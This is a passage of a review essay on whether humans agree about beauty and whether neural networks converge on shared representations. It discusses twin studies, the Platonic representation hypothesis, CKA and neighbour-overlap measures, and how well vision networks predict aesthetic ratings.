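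Other studies cast some doubt on whether people always agree most about faces. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings by more than 1,500 Australian twins. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes, so people agreed more about scenes than about faces. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 Americans rated everyday photographs for beauty, and they also agreed somewhat more about scenes than about pictures of people. However, few of the pictures of people were portraits, and some showed nude couples, whom women rated as more beautiful than men did.

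People do not always agree strongly about landscapes. Viewers' judgments of landscape videos correlated with the average of the other viewers' judgments at 0.39 to 0.54, compared with 0.31 to 0.43 for dance videos. But the researchers had chosen landscape and dance clips that divided viewers to a similar degree, so these figures don't measure how much people agree about landscapes in general.

### Why people agree more about some things

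Evolution may have shaped the agreement about faces, because faces carry information about potential mates. Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, points to preferences that emerge early in life and to agreement across cultures as evidence. Vessel and colleagues suggest more broadly that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgments of both matter for everyday behaviour. Judgments of art and architecture have few practical consequences for most people, which leaves more room for personal taste.

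Shared experience could produce the same pattern, because people tend to like what they have often seen, and members of one society see many of the same things. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) describes an experiment in which adults and four-year-olds both paid more attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. *Social influences on the beautiful face* (Mind Hacks, 2008) reports Bronstad and Russell's finding that family and friends agree more about which faces are attractive than strangers do. This fits the idea that experience shapes taste, although relatives also share genes, and friends may choose each other partly for their similar tastes.

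A third explanation is shared meaning. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* summarises Vessel and Rubin's argument that people agree about pictures of real things because those things have similar associations for them, whereas an abstract image suggests something different to each viewer. Buildings are hard to explain this way, because people agree much less about houses than about lakes, though both are equally easy to recognise. Defenders could reply that a house reminds different people of different homes. Art with recognisable subjects is also hard to explain. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, a model could predict the moment-to-moment beauty ratings of viewers it had not been trained on, but less accurately for *Loving Vincent*, a film made of oil paintings, than for *Home*. With only two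 films, the difference could have many causes.

The explanations make different predictions. If agreement comes from shared meaning, giving viewers the same story about an abstract painting should bring their ratings closer together. If it comes from experience, people who grew up seeing different faces should disagree more about faces. If it comes from an evolved preference, it should appear in infants and in societies with little outside contact. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) cites a study of this last kind, in which Americans and the Tsimane' rated each other's faces and agreed fairly well on attractiveness, both within and between the two groups. This is better evidence for an evolved preference than agreement among students in Vienna, however strong.

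Averaged over the three kinds of image, the ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.64, those of fraternal twins at 0.60 and those of unrelated people at 0.54. Sharing genes and an upbringing therefore raised the correlation by only about 0.1. The correlation of 0.54 between unrelated people could come from biology that all humans share or from a culture that Australians share, and a study of Australians alone can't show which.

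A study of a single population cannot separate preferences common to all humans from those common only to the raters' culture, so the beholder index counts both as shared taste. American musicians' ratings of chords, for example, would not have shown by themselves that the Tsimane' are indifferent to dissonance.

### Shared dimensions and personal weights

The beholder index measures how much private taste there is, but not how people's tastes differ. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, studied these differences using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The model places each item on eight dimensions that are the same for everyone, and uses a sample of each person's judgments to estimate how that person weighs the dimensions. Higashi then compared how well different versions predicted the person's other judgments. In one version, people can only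 give a dimension more or less weight than others do. A second also lets them reverse a dimension, so that what counts in an item's favour for most people counts against it for them. A third adds likes and dislikes for specific items that the dimensions can't explain.

For faces, differences in emphasis were generally enough to explain how people's ratings differed. In a set of 102 faces rated by 2,501 people, a model with no individual differences predicted a new person's ratings with a correlation of 0.590. Adding personal weights estimated from 20 ratings raised this to 0.622. In another dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and nobody's weights were, on the whole, opposite to the population's. The version of the model that allowed reversed preferences did slightly better in two of the face datasets, and Higashi could not explain why.

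People who value the same qualities but weight them differently can still rank things in opposite orders, as the two models that scored photographs by contrast and by symmetry did. People like this are certain to agree on which of two items is better only when one beats the other on every quality.

Personal weights mattered much more among 553 people who rated artworks. With 100 ratings from each person, using personal weights raised the correlation from 0.432 to 0.554, and allowing reversals raised it to 0.575. People differed most in how much they preferred figurative art, which depicts recognisable things, to abstract art. The population leaned towards figurative art, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract art. These raters were part of a single-peaked distribution rather than a separate group. The population's position was only 0.62 standard deviations from neutral, which in a normal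 distribution would put about 27% of people on the other side. When all the dimensions were taken together, only 9.6% of raters had weights that ran against the population's.

This minority nearly disappeared when different people rated some of the same artworks. Among 129 university students in Japan and China, only 3.1% had weights that, overall, ran against the population's. The average rating of an artwork predicted a student's own rating about as well (0.478) as the average rating of a landscape did (0.483), so the gap between art and landscapes that Vessel and colleagues found was almost absent. The two groups of raters differed in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, and Higashi could not tell which of these differences mattered. Students who reversed a dimension for art were no more likely than other students to reverse one for fashion or landscapes, so they were not contrarian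 in general. Higashi developed the hypotheses partly after seeing the data, so the results for art need confirmation from new raters.

### The average rater

Researchers often average everyone's ratings and treat the result as an item's beauty. Such averages can be very reliable even when people hardly agree. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the average of n people's ratings has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For 48 people whose ratings correlate at 0.2, this comes to 9.6/10.4, or 0.92, which is the reliability that Leder and colleagues reported for abstract art. Another 48 similar people would produce nearly the same averages, even though any two of them would agree only weakly. Kramer and colleagues warn that researchers often mistake this reliability for agreement, and note Hönekopp's finding that private taste can influence ratings as much as shared taste even when the reliability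 is 0.95.

Ratings of Brielmann and Pelli's photographs show the same contrast. The average ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, but two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40. Brielmann and Pelli attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to noise, which would make personal taste three quarters of all stable taste. That share is probably too high, because the percentages come from squared correlations. The beholder index uses the correlations themselves and puts the share at about 1 − 0.40/0.88, or 55%.

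An average rating can also be far from most of the individual ratings. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, looked for pictures with similar average ratings that divided people to different degrees. On a beauty scale from 1 to 7, a photograph of a bull terrier averaged 3.5 and one of a farm averaged 3.7. Most ratings of the farm were near the middle of the scale, but ratings of the dog were concentrated towards the two ends. This doesn't show how common such cases are, because Pombo and colleagues deliberately looked for disputed pictures and each picture had only 25 raters.

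Higashi's average ratings of art have a similar problem. They show a mild preference for figurative works, although many of the raters had a strong preference for or against them. A network that learns to predict average ratings may therefore learn a taste that few people have, and two such networks could agree with each other more than two people do. But if models follow the human pattern, they should agree most about faces and landscapes and least about art.

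## The evidence that models come to represent inputs alike

Two networks that learn from the same ratings of photographs are more likely to judge unrated photographs alike if they agree on which photographs are similar to each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that capable networks increasingly agree on which things are similar, even when one network has learned only from images and the other only from text.

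### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will form a statistical model of that world. Networks with different designs, training goals and data should therefore become more alike as they improve.

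Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their performance on a varied set of visual tasks, then compared their representations. The best performers had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether pictures close together in a vision model had captions close together in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Vision models that had learned from captioned images matched best, and further training to classify images weakened the match.

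They suggested several pressures that could drive convergence. A representation used for many tasks must meet many requirements, and few representations meet them all. If there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to find it than small ones. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to settle on a needlessly complicated representation of its own.

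Huh and colleagues also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. In this world, a camera or a writer records every event without losing any information, and a network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best representation f for this task satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

The left side is the inner product of two representations, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The logarithm on the right measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance, and c is a constant. If recording loses no information, these frequencies are the same for pictures and sentences, so a network trained on either ends up with the same inner products.

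Real pictures and sentences lose information. A photograph can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech, and Huh and colleagues conceded that models can't fully converge if their data contain different information. Consistent with this, more detailed captions made language models match vision models better. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that models may be growing alike partly because researchers try to make them all imitate people.

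### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

A network represents each input as a list of numbers. The hundredth number in one network's list has nothing to do with the hundredth in another's, so comparing the lists directly makes no sense. Quanta Magazine explains one popular solution with the linguist John Rupert Firth's idea that a word is known by the company it keeps. Researchers look at which inputs each network places close together, then compare those groupings across networks.

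Neighbour overlap, also called mutual k-nearest neighbours or mKNN, is the simplest such measure. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k inputs nearest to it in model A, and N_B(i) the k nearest in model B. With n inputs,

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the models have three neighbours in common for every input, the overlap is 0.3. In the Wikipedia experiment the highest overlap was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

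Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities. One puts each model's representations into a table with a row for each input and subtracts the average from each column. If the resulting tables are X and Y, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the columns of one table vary with the columns of the other, and the bottom scales the result so that identical representations score 1. If each model had only one number per input, CKA would be the square of the Pearson correlation between them.

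Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the original paper reported only a very weak trend for CKA, even among models of the same kind. The case for convergence therefore rested mainly on the other measure, neighbour overlap.

### Translating between models without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in the same pattern, it should be possible to match the two arrangements from the patterns alone, much as one could line up two maps without reading the place names. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one list of numbers. Their system, vec2vec, learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's from two sets of a million short passages, with no passage in both.

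During training, a second network learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. A translation could pass this test and still scramble the meanings, so vec2vec is also trained to recover the original embedding when it translates back and to preserve the similarities between passages.

The researchers tested the translations on batches of 8,192 passages, checking how often a translated embedding was closer to the right target than to any other. The success rate was 82% to 100%, depending on the pair of models, compared with about 0.01% by chance. Three of the five models were built on the same older language model, BERT, and their embeddings mostly matched without any translation, so the success rates among those three are less impressive. But the other two models' embeddings matched no other model's before translation, and pairs that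 included them also reached 82% to 100%.

Success depended on the kind of text. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to medical records, the success rate was 60% or less for most pairs and 1% for one. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts for each pair. Their conjecture covers only models with the same training objective and type of data, so in that respect it is narrower than the Platonic hypothesis. Within those limits, the results are good evidence of shared structure, since vec2vec used no other information. In principle, someone could train a read-out for beauty or politeness on one model's embeddings and run it on translated embeddings from another. If it worked, this would show that both models hold the information, but not that both would use it the same way.

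### How much similarity arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity tend to rise with a model's size even when the representations have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of entries in a representation. Suppose two unrelated representations each consist of d independent random numbers with a variance of 1. In a sample of n inputs, the squared covariance between a number in one and a number in the other averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the numerator of CKA is d²/(n − 1). The denominator is about d, so the CKA of the two representations is roughly d/n.

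This approximation works when d is much smaller than n. For larger d, the chance level is closer to d/(n + d), which approaches 1 as d grows. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated representations of 100 random numbers each would score about 0.09, and representations of 4,000 random numbers each would score about 0.8. In the Wikipedia experiment, which used 1,024 pairs, some models' representations had eight times as many numbers as there were inputs.

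Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), whatever the width. For 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.01.

Depth, the number of layers, inflates scores further. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will exceed a typical one. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw CKA can rise with size even if the models are no more alike.

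To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then recalculated the similarity. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise by chance. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and defined the calibrated score as

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, an observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, they take the best score in each shuffle too, so the threshold allows for the advantage of choosing.

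The comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to small distances showed no agreement after calibration. So more able language models matched vision models more closely on which inputs were nearest to a given input, but not on how near those inputs were.

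Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs they place closest together. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two models that agree on every distance between inputs must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

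Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation. They assume that each object has a few attributes from a long list, such as being furry, an animal or a pet, and that a model represents the object as a weighted sum of directions that stand for these attributes. If all models share the list but weight the attributes differently, two objects with many attributes in common will be close together in every capable model, but how close will vary.

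To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few active features. These features were often more alike across models than the original representations. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. We would expect this if the remaining disagreement comes partly from a shortage of examples.

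This explanation gives another reason why wider models might score higher on CKA. A representation with more entries has more room to keep the directions for different attributes apart, so some of the rise in similarity with width may be real. The explanation also resembles Higashi's account of human raters, who share a set of dimensions but weigh them differently. If models are like this, they could represent the same qualities in a painting and still rate it differently.

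### The dispute over local and global agreement

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours among larger sets of captioned images. As the set grew from 1,024 images to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be another car because there is nothing closer. In a large set, a vision model may match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the contents differently. They also found that agreement, which had risen with language ability, levelled off in recent models.

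Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall comes at least partly from a stricter test. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, so a larger set tests agreement at a finer scale. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, overlap was roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. But when Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, whereas copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights kept nearly the same overlap. The fall is therefore still evidence that vision and language models differ in fine detail. Taste often depends on such detail, because people usually choose between things of the same kind, such as two portraits or two songs.

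Another objection is that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than one way. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these properties with a measure that is global but ignores distances. The measure links each model's inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects them all, and counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap generally rose with the models' ability, even after calibration. When shared links counted for less if their lengths differed, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The paper concludes that models converge globally as well as locally on which inputs are related, but much less on distances.

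The global part of this conclusion is doubtful. A spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind. The tree therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increased with model size.

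Their main criticism is that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers sets its threshold by the pairs with the highest chance level of CKA, even if the models match best at other layers. Some layers have a much higher chance level than others because it depends less on a layer's width than on its effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its representations vary substantially. If a layer in one model has effective dimension PR_A and a layer in the other has PR_B, their average CKA after shuffling is √(PR_A × PR_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs.

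Suppose a small language model's best score is 0.50, with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model's best score is 0.55, with a threshold of 0.40. Calibration turns 0.50 into 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, and 0.55 into 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so the small model appears to match better. But if the large model's best match was in layers with a chance level of only 0.20, calibration subtracted too much. Shi and colleagues looked for such effects in four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

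| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers calibrated scores at a layer fixed in advance, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction in all four families. The correction can therefore erase a real trend, so Gröger and colleagues' report that the trend disappeared doesn't show that global convergence is absent.

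It doesn't show that global convergence is real either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant correlation. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before choosing the best, but it still reversed, to −0.88. Even neighbour overlap depended on technical choices. Midway through the BLOOMZ models, its correlation with model size was 0.84 when the researchers clipped extreme values, as in the original experiment, and −0.92 when they did not. Agreement on neighbours is still the best-supported form of convergence, but a trend in one family of models can result from how researchers process the numbers.

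### Shared training data

Many large models learn from the same sources. According to *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages, and the first three also learned from Wikipedia and books. To test whether this overlap makes representations more alike, Li and colleagues trained pairs of small image and language models and varied the share of training examples that the two models in a pair had in common, from none to all.

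CKA rose steadily with the overlap in nearly every case, including on kinds of data neither model had seen in training. The exceptions were among small image-generating models, which may have been too limited to learn good representations. The two models in each pair had the same architecture, so differences in width or depth can't explain the rise.

The models' training tasks also mattered. In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but their labels could differ. One model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name the shape, digit and colour together. The more the labels overlapped, the more alike the representations became. This supports Huh and colleagues' idea that shared tasks drive convergence, but it also means that models can converge because developers train them on the same tasks.

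All these models were small, so the experiments don't show how much of the similarity between today's large models comes from shared data. Even two models that share no training examples aren't fully independent if their examples came from the same collection, as they did here. If one person had chosen every picture in a collection for being attractive, two models trained on separate halves of it would both learn from that person's taste.

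### Before and after a decision

Most of these comparisons leave out what a model does with its representation. Usama and Chang's study of 800 reasoning problems is an exception. They trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and split the network at the first layer where the probe did better than chance. After this point, CKA fell from 0.875 to 0.274 on average, and by more than 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models. They concluded that models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

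Much of the higher figure may come from how many numbers the models use to represent each input. Models of these sizes typically use about 1,500 to 5,000, and with 800 inputs, that many unrelated random numbers per input would give a CKA of about 0.65 to 0.86. Real representations vary in fewer directions, so their chance level is probably lower, but Usama and Chang do not report it. CKA is even less reliable on small subsets. It was 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, but with so few inputs even random representations would score nearly 1.

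The drop after the decision is harder to attribute to width, which normally stays the same from layer to layer in such models. But effective dimension can change, so the chance level might also fall. The paper also gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for everything after the decision.

Untrained networks scored higher on CKA than trained ones. Width can't be the whole explanation, because untrained networks also shared more of their five nearest neighbours, with an overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained networks and about 0.006 by chance. The wording of the problems probably contributes, along with shared architecture, since even a network with random weights tends to give similar inputs similar representations. High similarity between two trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

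Usama and Chang's claim that models share information about correctness without using it is also uncertain. A probe moved from one model to another did barely better than always guessing the more common outcome, so erasing what it had found would probably change few answers even if the models did use that information.

Outside mathematics, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right. The reverse was true in mathematics, perhaps because there are fewer ways to reach a correct answer.

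### What the hypothesis predicts about taste and values

If the hypothesis is right, capable models should increasingly hold the same information about features that are useful for many tasks, such as what a picture shows and how its parts are arranged. Researchers should then be able to use many different models to predict human judgments that depend on those features.

If the hypothesis holds, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without exaggerating them. If the same is true of taste, large models trained on similar data should agree about what the people who produced the data admire. A model that learns which things occur together will learn, for example, that people often write "beautiful" next to "sunset". Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their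 observations, from a stronger one in which they recover reality itself. What people tend to praise is part of that structure, so on the modest reading two models could agree that sunsets are beautiful just because people often say so.

But the hypothesis doesn't predict which read-out a model will use. Models with identical representations can still rank photographs in opposite orders, like the two that scored them by contrast and by symmetry. A quality can also be too small a part of a representation to have much effect on a similarity score. Suppose two models each represented an input with 100 uncorrelated, equally variable numbers. If 99 were the same in both models and the last was a measure of beauty unrelated to the other model's, CKA would still be 0.99 in a large sample.

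Shared neighbourhoods would help models agree if similar things deserve similar ratings. A model could rate a new photograph simply by averaging the ratings of the ten photographs it represents most similarly. At an overlap of 0.16, two models would share fewer than two of those ten. They could still agree if the other photographs had similar ratings, which the overlap does not measure.

For moral and political values, the hypothesis offers less support. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is persuasive because their data are different, but pictures contain little information about whether free speech matters more than public order. Models learn about such questions mainly from text, and they share much of that text.

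## Vision networks and the beauty of photographs and faces

Much of what makes a photograph beautiful is visible in it, so vision networks have more relevant information for judging photographs than for answering political questions. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the representations in 180 vision networks could predict people's ratings of pictures. Engineers had built the networks for tasks such as recognising objects, estimating depth or matching pictures with captions, and none to predict feelings.

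### Predicting average ratings

The researchers used two sets of pictures. The first was the 900 everyday photographs that Brielmann and Pelli's participants had rated for beauty and other people had rated for pleasantness and arousal. The second was Vessel and colleagues' collection of faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks, which were rated only for beauty.

For each layer of a network, they recorded the representation of every picture and fitted a weighted sum to the average human ratings. A representation can have thousands of numbers, so with only 900 pictures a weighted sum could match the ratings perfectly just by memorising them. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimise

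Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where yᵢ is the average rating of picture i, xᵢ is its representation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also left out each picture in turn, fitted the weights to the rest and predicted the rating of the missing one. A network's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real averages at its best layer.

Across 72 networks trained to recognise objects, the correlation for beauty averaged 0.75 on the everyday photographs and 0.67 on the second set. It averaged 0.69 for arousal and 0.66 for pleasantness. To allow for noise, Conwell and colleagues divided the square of each correlation by the square of the ratings' reliability. By this measure, the networks explained an average of 53% of the explainable variance across the four sets of ratings, and the best network trained without captions explained 73%.

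These percentages are slightly too high. The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so the researchers should have divided the squared correlation by the reliability itself. This correction lowers the average from 53% to about 51%. The drop is larger for beauty in the second set, from 61% to 52%, because those ratings were noisier.

On the everyday photographs, the average network's predictions of beauty were closer to the group's average than 74% of individual raters were. On the second set they were closer than every single rater, though for pleasantness they were closer than only 17%. (The paper gives a typical rater's correlation with the others as 0.75 for beauty and 0.64 for pleasantness, but these two figures probably belong the other way round. Only then do they fit the 74% and the 17%, and 0.64 is also what Brielmann and Pelli's beauty ratings imply.)

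As with the model that ranked smells, this comparison favours the networks, because the researchers fitted each read-out to the average ratings while the raters gave only their own opinions.

When Conwell and colleagues fitted separate read-outs to individual raters, the correlations for beauty averaged only 0.43 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.67 across raters. People with more typical taste were more predictable. This may be partly because careless raters are both atypical and unpredictable, but private taste probably matters too.

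Predictions were also best where people agree most. In the second set, the average correlation was 0.88 for faces and 0.45 for art, and people agree more about faces than about art. The networks may therefore do worse on art mainly because there is less shared taste to predict.

A read-out that worked for one kind of picture often failed for another. Weights fitted to landscapes in one set predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46, but weights fitted to faces predicted the ratings of the everyday photographs with a correlation of only 0.06. If the networks had a single measure of beauty for everything, the weights for faces should have carried over better.

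### What training and language add

Conwell and colleagues tested which kinds of training help by comparing 24 networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different task on the same 4.5 million pictures of indoor scenes. The networks trained to recognise objects or scenes gave the best predictions, ahead of those trained for tasks such as detecting edges and estimating depth. All 24 did worse than networks of the same design trained on more varied pictures.

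Networks trained without human labels predicted ratings as well as networks trained on the same pictures to name objects (0.688 against 0.685). The deepest layers, which represent a picture's content more than its edges and textures, usually predicted ratings best. The correlation rose by an average of 0.42 from the first layer to the last.

Networks that learn to match pictures with captions did even better. The best version of OpenAI's CLIP, the most famous of these, explained 87% of the explainable variance, compared with 73% for the best network trained without captions. But CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and most of the other networks from about a million pictures. CLIP's captions also probably included many like "a beautiful sunset", so it may have learned directly which pictures people praise.

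*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by using networks with the same designs, trained on the same 15 million pictures. Adding captions to purely visual training raised the explained share of beauty ratings by about 7 percentage points, while replacing visual training with caption training made no significant difference. These captions, too, may have contained people's opinions of the pictures.

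The same researchers had a model write a caption for each photograph, then predicted the photograph's average beauty rating from a language model's representation of the caption. Their first attempt explained 39% of the explainable variance, and the best combination of caption writer and language model explained 60%. CLIP's representation of the photographs explained 83%. A good part of the average beauty rating therefore depends on content that a sentence can describe.

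### Where the preference comes from

The networks share the information needed to predict beauty, which is the weaker kind of agreement that probes can detect, but this doesn't mean that they prefer beautiful pictures. The preference comes from the people whose ratings the researchers used to fit the read-out. If the researchers multiplied every weight in the read-out by −1, the same network would rank the ugliest pictures highest, and nothing in the network would make that ranking less natural than the original.

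Two networks can both predict ratings accurately without making similar predictions. If each network's predictions correlate with the ratings at r, their correlation with each other could be as low as 2r² − 1, which is about 0.13 when r = 0.75. If the networks' errors were unrelated, the correlation would be r², or 0.56. In either case, some of the agreement would exist only because the researchers fitted both read-outs to the same ratings.

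In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), researchers adjusted several networks' representations of 1,854 pictures to predict which picture in a group people would pick as the odd one out. Before the adjustment, the correlation between two networks' patterns of similarity was typically 0.2 to 0.5. Afterwards the networks were much more alike, because the researchers had pulled them all towards the same human judgments.

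### Untrained networks and beautiful faces

Conwell and colleagues also compared each of the 72 object-recognition networks with a copy with random weights. The trained network predicted people's ratings better in every case, and the random copies explained only a small fraction of the variance.

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of "A Sense of Beauty"*, they reported that units sensitive to facial beauty appear in networks without any training. Human preferences entered the experiment at two points, although Petrova (2026) wrote in a news report on the study, *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, that this sensitivity needed no exposure to them.

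The first was how the faces were made. Shu and colleagues used an image generator to produce 150 faces of Asian women, then edited each one to be more or less beautiful. They moved every face's representation in the generator along the same direction, which was defined by earlier labels of facial beauty. In the main experiment, this gave eight levels of beauty.

They then showed the faces to AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, with random weights. They called a unit beauty-selective if its response varied significantly with the level of beauty (p < 0.01) but not with the direction the face was turned. In the last layer they studied, 2.4% of units qualified, compared with 1.39% in a trained AlexNet. At that threshold, up to about 1% of units could qualify by chance.

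Some selective units responded most to the least beautiful faces and others to the most beautiful, so the network as a whole had no preference for either. To turn the responses into judgments, Shu and colleagues trained a sorter, a simple program that used the responses of 256 units to pick the more beautiful of two faces. The levels of beauty served as the correct answers in training, so human preferences entered here for a second time.

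The sorter was more accurate with beauty-selective units than with other units or raw pixels. It was also more accurate when the two faces differed more in beauty. When both faces came from the same level, it could not reliably identify the one people had chosen as more beautiful. Either those faces were about equally beautiful, or the units responded to the editing and to little else that people find attractive.

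A test on real faces makes it less likely that the editing explains everything. Shu and colleagues had 100 people rate photographs of 200 women, and the sorter, trained only on generated faces, did better than chance at telling which were more attractive. But real faces may differ in some of the same simple ways as the edited ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully control lighting, background, face shape or hairstyle.

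The effect was also fragile. The selective units disappeared when the researchers lowered the average weight in the layer by 0.008 standard deviations. In the trained network the average was lower by 0.13, yet some selective units remained.

The two studies are compatible, because random weights scramble the information in a picture without destroying it. Conwell and colleagues used random weighted sums to shorten their longest representations, since these sums roughly preserve the distances between pictures. If faces differ mostly along one direction, a sorter can find that direction in a random network's responses. Everyday photographs differ in thousands of ways, and predicting whether people will prefer a lake to a snake requires something closer to recognising each of them. Training improves that kind of recognition, even if it leaves fewer units that happen to vary with the level of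 an edited face.

### Liked pictures and network activity

Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, looked for signs that a network responds differently to beautiful pictures on its own, which a read-out fitted to people's ratings can't show. They counted how many of a network's units were active for each picture. They used this number as a stand-in for the energy a brain would spend on seeing the picture, on the theory that people enjoy pictures that take little energy to process.

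Researchers showed VGG19, a network trained to recognise objects, 4,914 photographs, each rated for enjoyment by about 50 people. Photographs that people enjoyed more tended to activate slightly fewer of the network's units (Spearman correlation −0.16). This correlation is weak, but the researchers found it without fitting anything to the ratings.

Training probably strengthens a tendency that the architecture and the pictures already produce. According to the paper's summary, the relationship appeared only in the trained network, but 396 of 1,000 random networks also had a significant negative correlation, and in 18 of those the correlation was stronger than in the trained network.

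When Tang and colleagues gave each layer its own weight, they predicted 13.3% of the variance in enjoyment, more than with any of the random networks. This prediction again used a read-out fitted to people's ratings. In a second trained network, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.313, barely higher than the 0.309 of the best random network.

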